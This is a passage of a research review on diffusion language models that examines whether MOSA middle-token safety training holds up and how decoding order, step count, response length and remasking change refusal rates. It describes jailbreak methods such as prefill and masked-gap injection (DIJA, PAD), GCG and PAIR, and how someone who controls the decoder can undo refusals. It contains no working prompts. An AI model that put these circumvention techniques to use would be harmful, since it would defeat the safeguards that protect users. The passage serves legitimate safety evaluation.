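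The number of steps should then matter as well as the order. Wang and colleagues found that "sorry" and "can't" most often become the top prediction within the first 8 percent of steps. With 128 positions and 64 steps, the program commits two tokens in the first step, while the whole response is still blank. With 16 steps it commits eight, and none of the eight predictions can depend on the others. A 16-step run is also shorter than the 21 steps that refusal signals lasted, on average, in LLaDA's safe responses.

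## What does alignment built on an observed generation order take for granted?

In a left-to-right model, attackers try to make the response open with agreement and developers train it to open with a refusal, so both sides compete over the same few tokens. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, argued that developers can avoid this contest in diffusion language models. Training can affect any position in a response, but they argued that an attacker who can only write prompts mainly influences the beginning, because in practice these models fill in a response from left to right. They therefore trained a model to put refusals in the middle of its responses, a method they call MOSA (middle-token safety alignment). AAAI published the work in March 2026.

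MOSA relies on the left-to-right order but does not enforce it. Xie and colleagues observed the order in ordinary runs and treated it as a property of the model. Whether their defence works under another decoding schedule depends on whether the order really is a property of the model, whether the middle of a response matters as much as they think, and who controls the decoder.

### The case for the middle

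Xie and colleagues used prefills to find out which part of a response matters most for safety. In a diffusion model, a prefill can go at any position. For 100 harmful questions from AdvBench, a standard test set, they fixed a short phrase at token 1, 40, 80, 120 or 160 of LLaDA-8B-Instruct's response. GPT-4.1 then scored the harmfulness of each finished response from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as a successful attack.

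Phrases placed later in the response did more damage. When the phrase came at the start, responses were short, and the model often agreed at first but soon went back to refusing. With a phrase in the middle, the model sometimes refused at first, then answered the question, in keeping with the phrase further on. Xie and colleagues concluded that the middle tokens matter more than the first ones.

Xie and colleagues then measured how far an attacker can influence the middle of the response through the prompt. They adapted GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a string that makes a chosen phrase more likely when added to the prompt. On 100 AdvBench questions, the attack succeeded 33 percent of the time when it targeted the first token and 2 percent when it targeted the thirtieth. They regard GCG as an upper limit on this kind of influence, since ordinary users have no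 access to gradients.

The 2 percent may partly reflect the attack's target. The attack tried to make the phrase likely at exactly the thirtieth position when the whole response was still masked. At that stage, any particular phrase has a low probability at any particular position, whether it is harmful or not. Xie and colleagues also asked the model in a plain-language prompt to start a given phrase at a given word of its response, and it couldn't. That task requires counting words in advance, so the failure is weak evidence about safety.

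To explain why the middle was hard to reach, they recorded the order in which the model generated tokens. They took 50 prompts from AdvBench and from Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and had the model write 128-token responses in 32 steps. At each step they noted the average position of the newly committed tokens. This average rose almost linearly with the step number, and the curves for harmful and harmless prompts were nearly identical. They took this as evidence of an "input-independent, inherent bias of the model".

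### A reward for refusing in the middle

MOSA defines the middle as tokens 20 to 60 of the response. Xie and colleagues chose this window to lie beyond the attacker's influence but early enough to cut a harmful response short. They wrote a set of refusal sentences, each containing an end-of-sentence token, and a set of harmful sentences. At each training step, the program picks one sentence from each set at random. It slides the sentence along the window, adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives its tokens at each placement, and keeps the highest total:

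$$S(s) = \max_{20 \le k \le 60} \; \sum_{j=1}^{|s|} \log p_\theta(s_j \text{ at position } k + j - 1)$$

The reward is the score of the refusal $s^+$ minus that of the harmful sentence $s^-$, and training maximizes it together with a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[S(s^+) - S(s^-) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is 0.05. The end-of-sentence token works as what Xie and colleagues call a "breaker". If an attack has already made the first tokens compliant, the refusal should end the response before it gets far.

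During training the reward rose quickly and settled at about 15 to 18. If the reward uses natural logarithms, the refusal sentence was then between 3 million and 66 million times as probable as the harmful sentence, with each at its best placement. Training can also raise the reward by making the harmful sentence less probable, so this ratio doesn't show that the refusal itself was likely.

Training took only about 12 minutes on two GPUs, using 3,000 harmful questions from the SORRY-Bench dataset. General ability hardly changed. The model's score fell from 69.8 to 68.3 on GSM8K and from 32.8 to 30.4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Xie and colleagues did not report how often the trained model refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

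### Results against eight attacks

Xie and colleagues tested the model against eight attacks that need no access to its internals. They trained a comparison model the same way, except that they applied the reward to the first tokens of the response. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, in percent, as scored by their own judge.

| Attack | LLaDA, original | LLaDA, first-token training | LLaDA, MOSA | Dream, MOSA |
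|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar | 74.5 | 23.5 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| TAP | 79.1 | 29.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Speakeasy | 69.8 | 22.4 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| AOS | 65.2 | 32.4 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| PAL | 72.8 | 36.4 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| EPT | 78.4 | 28.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| DIA | 66.7 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| AdvPrefix | 79.5 | 29.8 | 6.8 | 5.9 |

MOSA did better than first-token training against every attack. It was weakest against Avatar and Speakeasy, which disguise the intent of a request instead of trying to control particular tokens. On HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests, Avatar succeeded against the MOSA-trained LLaDA in 14.7 percent of cases and Speakeasy in 14.5 percent.

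It is harder to tell how much of this improvement consists of refusals. Xie and colleagues noticed that when an attack got the response started and the refusal then appeared in the middle, the rest of the text often became incoherent. Their second judge, from the StrongREJECT benchmark, counts an attack as successful only if the response scores above 4 for both being convincing and being specific. A response that breaks off or turns to nonsense around the fortieth token will rarely score that high, regardless of what it began to reveal. This standard is reasonable for someone worried about usable instructions, but it gives MOSA credit for broken text as well as for refusals.

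When they checked their own judge against five human labelers on 100 responses from Llama-2-7B, it wrongly flagged 12 percent of the harmless ones. A judge with that error rate would report an attack success rate of about 12 percent for a model that never complied, yet MOSA scores below 4 percent on EPT. The judge must therefore make fewer such errors on MOSA's responses than on the responses used to check it, so we can infer little about its accuracy here from the human check. The StrongREJECT judge gives broadly similar rates, which lends the results some support.

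Xie and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about MOSA. They repeated the GCG attack on the trained model, aiming at the thirtieth token, and it succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. They then redirected three of the eight attacks (TAP, EPT and AdvPrefix) from the first tokens to the middle ones, and success rates stayed between 3.8 and 5.1 percent. These experiments are useful tests of cleverer prompts, but the attacker never changed the decoding schedule or wrote into the response.

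The Dream results, which appear only in the preprint, suggest that MOSA also works on a model other than LLaDA, but the HarmBench figures are better evidence of this than the AdvBench figures. On AdvBench, across eight attacks, two judges and two training methods, all 32 figures for the trained versions of Dream are between 0.84 and 0.88 times the corresponding LLaDA figures. For the untrained models, the ratio varies from 0.80 to 1.15. Separate experiments on two different models would not normally match so closely, and Xie and colleagues don't comment on it. The HarmBench results for Dream show no such pattern, though one of them is still 12.8 percent against Speakeasy.

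### Does the order come from the model or from the decoder?

A decoder that fills blocks one after another will produce a rising curve whatever order the model would otherwise follow. Suppose the order measurement, with its 128 positions and 32 steps, used a block length of 32, which is typical for LLaDA. The decoder would finish positions 1 to 32 in the first eight steps, positions 33 to 64 in the next eight, and so on. Even if it chose positions at random within each block, the average position would rise from 16.5 to 48.5, 80.5 and 112.5, and its correlation with the step number would be 0.97. With a single block of 128 and random choices, the correlation would be zero.

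Neither version of the MOSA paper states the block length, the remasking rule or the temperature, and the AAAI version links to the preprint but not to any code. Random choices within blocks of 32 would give a staircase rather than a straight line, but choosing by confidence within each block would smooth out the steps. The published description therefore doesn't show how much of the observed order comes from the model and how much from the decoder. An illustration in the paper shows that the order was not strictly left to right, since the model commits "sorry" at the third position before filling in "I am" in front of it.

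Apple's *DiffuCoder* (2025), a study built around a diffusion model for writing code, provides better evidence of how much the model itself contributes to the order. Apple's researchers measured how often a model fills the leftmost remaining mask, and how often it fills the position directly after the last one filled. Using low-confidence remasking with 512 positions and 512 steps, they found that LLaDA, Dream and their own model all leaned towards left-to-right order on both measures, but a substantial share of tokens followed neither pattern. Generation was less sequential for code than for mathematics.

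The tendency to fill in positions near the prompt first has a plausible cause in the model. At the first step, when the whole response is blank, the model is most confident about the positions just after the prompt, where it has the most nearby context. Xie and colleagues offer much the same explanation. But confidence affects the generation order only if the selection rule uses it. Under a random rule, the model would be just as confident about those positions, but the order would still be random.

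The model's influence on generation order also depends on how it was trained. In Apple's comparison, models adapted from left-to-right models, such as Dream, generated text more sequentially than LLaDA, which was trained from scratch. Further training made Apple's own model sometimes more sequential and sometimes less, so an order measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

Temperature also changes the order, which it can't do in a left-to-right model. *DiffuCoder* reports that raising the temperature diversifies both the choice of tokens and the order of generation, and that going from 0.2 to 1.0 made the order clearly less sequential. This happens in decoders that draw a candidate at every position and then rank the candidates by probability. Suppose one position has two possible tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and another has two with 0.5 each. Greedy decoding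 always fills the first position before the other. At a temperature of 1, the decoder draws the 0.4 token in 40 percent of runs, and the other position then goes first.

Xie and colleagues' claim that the order doesn't depend on the input is also open to doubt. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) analyses fork tokens, where the text could go several ways, and anchors, which are easier to predict and help determine the fork. If the gap in confidence is large enough, low-confidence remasking fills in every anchor before the fork, whereas left-to-right order fills in the fork when it reaches that position. The choice between refusing and complying looks like a fork whenever the model is uncertain which to do. The model is probably confident about harmless questions and about the plain ones in AdvBench, most of which LLaDA refuses. The order is more likely to depart from left-to-right on disguised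 requests, and Xie and colleagues don't report measuring it on those.

Some tuning would keep the order sequential. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) varied LLaDA's block length from 1 to 512 in 512-token responses. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, LLaDA-8B-Instruct solved 7.9 percent of problems with blocks of 1, which force left-to-right order, and 1.5 percent with a single block of 512. A deployer who tunes this model for code will therefore choose short blocks and get the order that Xie and colleagues observed.

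A change of order also need not change the text. *From Interface to Inference* (2026) compared the code that Apple's models wrote in entropy order with what they wrote strictly from left to right. The similarity was 0.81 to 0.89 for the instruction-tuned model and at least 0.98 for the version with further reinforcement learning, even though Apple's researchers had found that this further training made the order less sequential. The training probably made the model more certain of its tokens, so that different orders produce the same program. If so, a change of order should affect refusals most on requests where the model is close to undecided.

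### Does the middle matter most?

Xie and colleagues varied both the phrase and its position in their prefill test. They used phrases that agree to help at the start of the response and phrases that announce a further step in the middle. Wang and colleagues varied only the position of each phrase. They fixed the phrase in a 128-token response before generation began, used the harmful requests from StrongREJECT, and had Llama-Guard-3-8B judge the results. They tested the safety-trained models with a phrase that agreed to help and announced a list of steps. The other phrase was a refusal, shown here for the base models. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

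| Phrase begins near | LLaDA, agreeing phrase | Dream, agreeing phrase | LLaDA base, refusing phrase | Dream base, refusing phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.29 | 1.92 | 86.26 | 66.45 |
| Token 1 | 93.93 | 74.12 | 7.67 | 10.86 |
| Token 16 | 71.88 | 31.63 | 16.61 | 24.60 |
| Token 32 | 51.12 | 20.45 | 35.14 | 35.78 |
| Token 64 | 38.34 | 5.11 | 35.46 | 48.56 |
| Token 96 | 29.71 | 5.11 | 41.85 | 60.38 |

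The trend is the reverse of the one Xie and colleagues reported. An agreeing phrase does the most harm at the start, and a refusing phrase does the most good there. Li and colleagues' results with forced openings are consistent with this.

The choice of phrases can explain much of the conflict. Five of the eight starting phrases that Xie and colleagues list are only promises to help and don't lead into an answer, so the model can still refuse after them. A phrase in the middle that introduces a further step implies that earlier steps come before it, and the model has to fill those positions too. A fair comparison would try both kinds of phrase at every position, which neither group did.

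Wang and colleagues' test is also biased, because a phrase that begins at token 96 of 128 leaves fewer than 32 tokens for the instructions it introduces. Some of the decline may therefore come from lack of room. Xie and colleagues must have used longer responses, since their last phrase began at token 160. The two groups also used different requests and judges.

Wang and colleagues' figures do show that the middle is vulnerable. Even at token 96, the phrase raised LLaDA's attack success rate from about 1 percent to 30 percent, and some of these responses opened with a full refusal before giving the steps. Dream was much less affected there, at 5 percent. The middle is therefore worth defending, at least in LLaDA, but the figures don't support the claim that it matters more than the start.

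MOSA's clear advantage over first-token training still needs explaining. LLaDA may already have had safety training that works mainly at the start of a response. More training there would then partly repeat the existing training, while MOSA added a second barrier further on, along with a token that ends the response. If so, the two barriers complement each other, and MOSA needs the first one to stay in place.

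### Who controls the decoder?

Xie and colleagues assume an attacker who can send any number of prompts but sees only the responses. They justify this by noting that more people use closed commercial models than open ones. The assumption fits a hosted diffusion model whose provider doesn't expose the decoding schedule, but not LLaDA and Dream, the models they trained, which anyone can run with an altered decoder.

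Their prefill test already relied on that kind of access, since it fixed words inside the response, and it got past LLaDA's refusals. They don't report repeating the test on the MOSA-trained model, though they already had everything they needed to do so. Repeating it would have been the most direct check of whether the training had strengthened the middle of the response.

Some attacks, such as DIJA, write into the response by supplying text with masked gaps for the model to fill. Jeung and colleagues measured a success rate of 82.9 percent for DIJA against LLaDA-8B-Instruct, while Wang and colleagues measured between 8 and 40.5 percent depending on the benchmark. The spread shows how much such figures depend on requests, settings and judges. Neither group tested MOSA. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, a software vendor's list of vulnerabilities, mentions MOSA only as an example of training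 methods that don't teach a model to recover from a harmful half-finished response.

A provider that lengthens the blocks or raises the temperature can also move its model away from the observed order by accident.

### What other schedules would do to MOSA

No published experiment seems to have run a MOSA-trained model under a different unmasking order, so the effects have to be inferred. A different order wouldn't necessarily weaken safety. Left-to-right order keeps attackers who write prompts from manipulating the middle of the response, but it also delays the refusal. With four tokens per step in strict left-to-right order, the model commits 16 tokens before the step that reaches token 20. If those tokens comply with the request, the model has to refuse despite them, and Jeung and colleagues found that the effect of safety training fades as harmful tokens accumulate.

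An order that reaches the middle sooner could therefore help. When Wang and colleagues placed a refusal at token 32 from the start of generation, the LLaDA base model's attack success rate fell from 86 to 35 percent. MOSA training may itself produce such an order, because it makes refusal words in the window more probable, and low-confidence remasking may then commit them earlier if the blocks are long enough. Xie and colleagues asked whether their training had changed the model's tendency to generate sequentially, but they tested this by repeating the GCG attack and did not report a new measurement of the order.

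In random order, decoding would usually start filling the window almost at once. The window covers 41 of the 128 positions, so a first step that commits four tokens at random has a 79 percent chance of including at least one position in it. The result may not be a refusal, however. If the model gives similar probability to starting the refusal sentence at token 25 and at token 26, each position in the window has two neighbouring words of that sentence as likely candidates, and committing several positions independently can scramble the sentence. The reward lessens this risk somewhat by scoring only the best placement, which should favour one starting point. Random order would also weaken the argument that attackers can't reach the middle, since the program might fill those positions first.

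Decoding from right to left would generate the refusal late. With four tokens per step, the program would fill the last 68 positions in 17 steps before it reached the window. If those positions contained a harmful answer, the model would have to predict a refusal next to it. If it did, the end-of-sentence token would precede the harmful text, and a program that cuts the response at the first such token would discard all 68 positions. In that case, MOSA could work better than it does with left-to-right decoding. But the cut is a rule of the decoding program, so whoever runs the program can leave it out.

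Response length also matters. A response with fewer than 20 positions has no window, so the only protection is the model's refusals at the start. A response of 32 positions includes only 13 of the window's 41, which may be too few for a whole refusal sentence and its end token. Responses this short can do less harm because they have no room for long instructions, but the harmful answer to some requests is a single name or number.

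## Do refusals hold when the unmasking order, step count or remasking rule changes?

Changing the unmasking order usually has little effect on the safety of LLaDA and Dream without added defences. In direct comparisons by three research groups, most changes moved the attack success rate by only a few points. Response length can have a larger effect. No published test seems to isolate the effect of step count on refusals, and none of these comparisons let the decoder remask a committed token.

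### Five orders, three attacks

Jeung and colleagues ran three attacks on three models, varying the order in which the program filled in the response. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording a harmful request based on the target's replies. ReNeLLM rewords the request and embeds it in another task, such as completing code or filling in a table. DIJA supplies text with masked gaps. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

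| Model and attack | Left to right | Right to left | Confidence | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAIR | 71.3 | 76.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| LLaDA, ReNeLLM | 51.9 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 58.1 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 81.3 | 79.4 | 83.1 | 84.4 | 76.9 |
| LLaDA-1.5, PAIR | 72.5 | 74.4 | 70.0 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5, ReNeLLM | 54.4 | 50.0 | 57.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 78.8 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 84.4 |
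| Dream, PAIR | 19.4 | 0.6 | 11.3 | 18.8 | 11.3 |
| Dream, ReNeLLM | 49.4 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 50.0 | 11.9 |
| Dream, DIJA | 87.5 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |

Each figure rests on 160 requests, the first 160 in HarmBench. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent requests, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a rate of 75 percent, the standard error is 3.4 points. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 4.8 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of less than about 10 points.

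For the two LLaDA models, the highest- and lowest-scoring orders differ by 5.6 to 7.6 points in every row. Five independent samples of this size would typically spread over 7 to 9 points even if order had no effect.

This calculation is too cautious in one respect, because all five columns start from the same 160 requests and part of the chance error cancels out. When Jeung and colleagues repeated the DIJA test on LLaDA with three random seeds in confidence order, the rate varied by only about 0.3 points, whereas the five orders differ by 7.5. Some of the differences may therefore be real for these requests. A sharper test would count how many requests changed outcome in each direction between two orders, but that requires results for each request, not just totals.

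Even if some differences are real, no order was the safest for both LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 against any of the three attacks. For example, random order gave LLaDA its lowest DIJA rate and LLaDA-1.5 its highest, although LLaDA-1.5 is only a further-trained version of LLaDA.

### Dream from right to left

Dream's rates vary much more. When it fills in the response from right to left, PAIR succeeds in 0.6 percent of cases and ReNeLLM in none. Jeung and colleagues warn that these low rates are not evidence of a strong defence, because Dream mostly produces end-of-text tokens in that order. They suspect this happens because Dream's training started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model.

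*Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) describes a related tendency in diffusion models generally. When the response is long, the model may be most confident about end-of-text tokens at the last positions. Right-to-left unmasking starts at those positions. Once the model has committed an end-of-text token at position 512, the last position in these tests, it is likely to predict the same token for position 511, and end-of-text tokens can fill the response back to the first position.

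A judge labels an empty response safe because it contains nothing harmful, but Dream would presumably leave harmless questions unanswered too. DIJA still succeeded 85 percent of the time in this order, probably because the text around its gaps gave the model something to continue. The near-zero rates therefore reflect broken output and don't show whether Dream refuses.

The ReNeLLM result is harder to interpret. The attack succeeded 11.9 percent of the time in random order and 40.6 percent in confidence order, a gap of about six standard errors that Jeung and colleagues don't explain. Random order may have garbled the code and tables that ReNeLLM's prompts call for, but it doesn't seem to ruin everything Dream writes, since PAIR did equally well in both orders.

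The choice of unmasking order may also have made Dream look safer. Jeung and colleagues used confidence order for their main safety tests but the entropy rule to measure Dream's general abilities. PAIR attacks succeeded in 18.8 percent of cases under the entropy rule, compared with 11.3 percent under confidence order, and ReNeLLM attacks in 50.0 percent compared with 40.6. Each difference is a little under two standard errors, so chance could account for it. If the differences are real, the main safety results understate the risk of running Dream with the entropy rule.

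### Does confidence-based selection discard refusals?

Li and colleagues compared the usual confidence-based selection with random selection, again in 128-position responses. WildJailbreak is a set of disguised harmful requests. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to search for prompts that get past refusals. PAD, like DIJA, puts text among the masked positions. The first four rows give attack success rates and the last gives accuracy, all in percent.

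| Test | LLaDA, confidence | LLaDA, random | Dream, confidence | Dream, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 23.95 | 20.65 | 3.30 | 2.30 |
| AutoDAN | 39.23 | 29.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PAD | 93.65 | 88.65 | 99.23 | 96.35 |
| DIJA | 98.65 | 95.96 | 99.23 | 79.23 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 74.68 | 63.91 | 77.48 | 70.58 |

Random selection never raised the attack success rate. The percentages are consistent with 2,000 WildJailbreak requests and 520 requests for each of the other attacks. At those sample sizes, LLaDA's improvement is about 2.5 standard errors on WildJailbreak and 3.3 on AutoDAN, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The study's introduction gives the WildJailbreak difference as about 10.3 percentage points instead of 3.3, with no explanation for the discrepancy.

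Li and colleagues think confidence-based selection discards refusals. Suppose "Here" has a probability of 0.70 at one position and "sorry" has 0.60 at another, and the program can keep only one. The confidence rule always keeps "Here" and remasks the other position. The next predictions take "Here" as given, so "sorry" becomes less likely, and the program may never commit it. Random selection would keep "sorry" half the time. Wang and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They found that refusal words were often the top predictions in unsafe responses but rarely appeared in the text.

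By the same reasoning, random selection can also weaken refusals. If "sorry" has a confidence of 0.70 and "Here" has 0.60, the confidence rule always keeps the refusal, while random selection keeps it only half the time. Random selection should therefore make the model safer on disguised requests, where compliance tends to have the higher confidence, and less safe wherever the model is more confident about refusing.

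A privacy test suggests that random unmasking order can make models less safe than confidence order. In *TrustLDM*, Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had four diffusion models play a database manager and asked them for sensitive personal information, with 500 examples per model. The models leaked it in 53.8 percent of cases in random order and 42.0 percent in confidence order. Mo and colleagues explain this by reversing Li and colleagues' argument. They say that words that protect privacy tend to have high confidence early on, so the confidence rule commits them first. The test counted a leak only when the response contained the exact information, so garbled text would have lowered the rate for random order, which makes its higher rate more convincing.

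Garbled output may explain part of LLaDA's apparent safety improvement under random selection. Its GSM8K accuracy and the attack success rate on WildJailbreak both fell by 14 percent of their original values. Li and colleagues told their judge to count filler and irrelevant content as a safe refusal, so a garbled attempt to comply would count as safe. AutoDAN's success rate fell by about a quarter, which is harder to explain by garbling alone.

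The choice of judge also changed the result far more than the choice of order. On the same LLaDA responses to WildJailbreak, the attack success rate was 23.95 percent with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 7.75 percent with Llama Guard. Human reviewers checked 200 of the responses and found a rate of 22.5 percent, so the GPT-4o-mini figure is probably more accurate.

Dream's 20-point drop against DIJA is the largest in the table, but Jeung and colleagues found a difference of only 1.3 points when they tested the same attack on the same model (84.4 percent in confidence order and 83.1 in random order). Their requests were different, and their responses were four times as long. An order effect measured with one set of requests and settings may disappear with another.

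### Attacks near the ceiling, requests near the floor

When an attack already succeeds almost every time, a worse unmasking order can raise its success rate only slightly. An order that multiplies the odds of a harmful response by 1.5 would raise a 50 percent rate to 60 percent, which a test with several hundred requests could detect, but it would raise a 95 percent rate only to 96.6 percent. Most of the PAD and DIJA success rates are about this high, so their stability across orders is weak evidence that order doesn't matter.

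Plain harmful requests avoid the ceiling, but many are so easy to refuse that the rate of harmful responses is near zero, where an effect is also hard to detect. The same change in the odds would raise a rate of 1 percent to only 1.5 percent. Mo and colleagues tested their four models on plain requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, using six unmasking orders, the five above plus a margin rule. The average rate of harmful responses was between 0 and 2 percent in every order. This is the best direct evidence that changing the order doesn't by itself stop models from refusing, but it can't rule out a moderate effect on harder requests.

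The orders in that test may also have been more alike than you would expect from their names. Mo and colleagues used 256 positions, 256 steps and a block length of 64. If the block length applied to every order, even a right-to-left run would have filled positions 1 to 64 before any others, so the start of the response would still have come early.

Plain requests from HarmBench would make a better test. LLaDA complied with 14.6 percent of them in Jeung and colleagues' study and 28.75 percent in Wang and colleagues', so either a rise or a fall could be visible. But neither group tested these requests under several unmasking orders.

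Unmasking order made a clear difference when Mo and colleagues inserted text around the masked response. In one condition they put a short misleading text after the response, and in the other they also put an agreeing phrase before it. The table gives the percentage of responses to AdvBench requests that were harmful, averaged over the four models.

| Order | Text after the response | Text before and after |
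|---|---|---|
| Random | 41 | 63 |
| Left to right | 40 | 90 |
| Right to left | 54 | 69 |
| Entropy | 41 | 81 |
| Confidence | 37 | 75 |
| Margin | 35 | 76 |

Each figure is based on 200 responses (50 requests to each of four models), so the standard error of a difference is at most about 5 points. Right-to-left order is the most dangerous when text is inserted only after the response, probably because it starts next to that text. When an agreeing phrase is also inserted before the response, left-to-right order, which starts next to that phrase, becomes the most dangerous. Random order has the lowest rate in the second column, but Mo and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the text it produces.

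A deployer can't choose the safest order without knowing where an attacker's text will be. Mo and colleagues also used an automatic search that adjusted the inserted text, the order and the response length together. It produced harmful responses to 98 to 100 percent of requests on all four models. Because the text changed too, this result doesn't show how much the schedule contributed.

### Longer responses

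Of all the schedule settings, response length had the largest reported effect on responses to plain harmful requests. In Mo and colleagues' tests, about 1 percent of responses were harmful when the length was set to 128 or 256 positions, and about 14 percent were harmful at 1,024. They suggest that longer responses give the model more chances to drift into unsafe content.

The number of steps may partly explain the extra harm. If it stayed at its default of 256, the program committed one token per step in the 256-position responses and four per step in the longest ones. The experiment would then have changed both the response length and the number of tokens committed per step, and the extra harm could come from committing several tokens together.

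The effect of length varied by attack. With a long misleading text after the response, the harmful rate on AdvBench requests reached 75 percent at 512 positions and fell sharply at 1,024. With text on both sides, it peaked at around 256. Mo and colleagues read the outputs and found that many of the longest were repetitive or meaningless, so the drop reflects worse text more than a return of refusals.

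Jeung and colleagues ran the PAIR attack on LLaDA-1.5 at different response lengths and found that it succeeded less often as responses got shorter. Two versions of the model with further training didn't follow this pattern. One, trained to refuse harmful requests, was unusually vulnerable at 256 positions, where the attack succeeded more often than on the original model. The other, trained only on safe examples, was more vulnerable at 64 positions than at 128 or 256. A developer who measures refusals at one length therefore can't assume that shorter responses are safer, or that extra training helps at every length.

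Studies use different default generation lengths. Jeung and colleagues chose 512 tokens because attacks succeeded consistently at that length, which made the test demanding. Wang and colleagues used 128 in their prefill tests, as did Li and colleagues in their main tests. Tests at 128 would miss the kind of failure that Mo and colleagues found at 1,024.

Block length mattered much less. When Mo and colleagues varied it from 16 to 128, the harmful rate changed only slightly, with or without inserted text. This may be because confidence-based rules tend to unmask tokens roughly left to right anyway, so shorter blocks add little restriction. The longest block was only half the default response length. A single block covering a long response is a different case because the program could start by placing an end-of-text token at the far end, setting the response's length before its content.

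### Fewer steps and faster decoding

No published experiment seems to vary only the number of steps and count refusals. Developers of most fast decoding methods also seem to measure accuracy and speed but not refusals. Comparing studies that happened to use different step counts is no substitute. PAIR succeeded against LLaDA 77.5 percent of the time in Jeung and colleagues' main tests and 48 percent of the time in Wang and colleagues'. That gap is several times larger than any Jeung and colleagues found between unmasking orders for LLaDA, but the two groups also used different requests, judges and numbers of attack attempts.

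The accuracy results at least show how much a faster schedule can change a response. In *dParallel* (2025), decoding with a fixed 64 steps solved 16.7 percent of problems on the MATH benchmark, while committing tokens above a confidence threshold solved 38.9 percent in 93 steps. The extra steps explain only part of such gaps. On another reasoning task in the same study, 64 fixed steps gave 59.0 percent accuracy, while a threshold rule gave 81.9 percent in 61 steps.

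Refusals might follow the same pattern. When refusing and complying are about equally likely at the start of a response, a threshold rule would slow down, and each token it committed there could depend on the one before. A fixed schedule with few steps would commit several of those tokens together. Threshold rules should then preserve refusals better than fixed schedules of the same speed, but this is a prediction from accuracy results.

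Parallel decoding harms some tasks more than others. *ParallelBench* (2025) reports severe quality losses even on tasks that are trivial for people and for left-to-right models. Instruction following is perhaps the closest of the usual benchmarks to refusal, since both depend on whether the whole response meets a requirement. *Balance-Aware Pivot Selection for Parallel Diffusion LLM Decoding* (2026) found that, on instruction-following tasks, fast decoding sometimes ends a response before it has the structure the user asked for.

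Like garbled text, responses that end early would complicate any test of refusals, because a judge may label a fragment safe even though the model had started to comply. A tester would have to count refusals separately from responses that were garbled or cut short.

### When the program can reopen a refusal

In all the comparisons of unmasking order above, committed tokens were final, so an early "sorry" could remain even if another word had become more likely by a later step. With remasking, committed tokens can be replaced, whether they belong to a refusal or a compliant answer.

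In P2, a rule that allows reopening, the program decides how many positions should be full after each run of the network. For a response of $L$ positions and $T$ runs, the number after run $t$ is

$$k_t = \lceil Lt/T \rceil$$

With 256 positions and eight runs, $k_t$ is 32 after the first run, 64 after the second, and so on. The program scores all 256 positions, keeps or fills the $k_t$ with the highest scores, and masks the rest. *ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that scores a filled position by the probability the network now gives to the token already there. A refusal word then stays only if it ranks in the top $k_t$ after every run, so the program masks "sorry" if it ranks 65th after the second run.

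Remasking low-scoring tokens could, in principle, make the output safer or less safe. If the rest of the text is also a refusal, "sorry" fits well and should keep a high score. If compliant words have appeared further on, its score will probably fall, and the network will predict that position again with those words as context. Jeung and colleagues found that safety training has less effect as harmful tokens accumulate, so the second prediction may well be less safe than the first. But a compliant opening could also be remasked, and the network could then replace it with a refusal.

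*Re-Mask and Redirect* (Singh, 2026) found that someone who controls the decoder can exploit reopening tokens to undo refusals. Reopening alone usually led the model back to refusing and produced harmful responses in only 4.4 percent of cases. That low rate is reassuring about accidental harm, but it comes from a single deliberate intervention, and a decoder that reopens tokens throughout a run may behave differently.

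Deployers have a strong reason to use decoders that can reopen filled positions. Shibaev and colleagues trained a policy with about 0.3 million parameters to decide which positions LLaDA-8B-Instruct should fill, keep or reopen, without changing LLaDA's weights. With eight runs of the network for a 256-position response, LLaDA scored 50.0 percent on GSM8K using this policy, compared with 38.3 percent using a version that couldn't reopen positions. On MATH500, which has harder problems, the scores were 20.0 and 15.0 percent.

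The policy's reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For each training question, the program generates eight responses and gives each a reward $R$ of 1 or 0. Training then reinforces the decisions behind a response according to how far it beat the group's average:

$$A = \frac{R - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If all eight responses earn the same reward, the program discards the question. The training questions came from mathematics and programming, where a refusal always earns zero. Adding harmful requests wouldn't help without a different reward, because no response to them has a correct final answer, so the program would discard them all.

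Nothing else in the training protects refusals either. Shibaev and colleagues left out the penalty that often keeps a trained policy close to a reference policy. Their policy starts from the confidence-based rule and learns corrections to it, which also apply to requests unlike anything in its training. Because the policy takes LLaDA's internal activations as input, it could treat a harmful request quite differently from an arithmetic problem. They evaluated it on mathematics and code, so their results don't show whether it would keep a refusal or reopen it.

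Two other learned decoders, G-Star and BackPlay, which Shibaev and colleagues discuss as earlier work, instead learn from reference texts to detect tokens that look like errors and mask them again. Whether they treat "sorry" as an error presumably depends on whether their reference texts include refusals.

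## How much do temperature and sampling settings alone weaken refusals?

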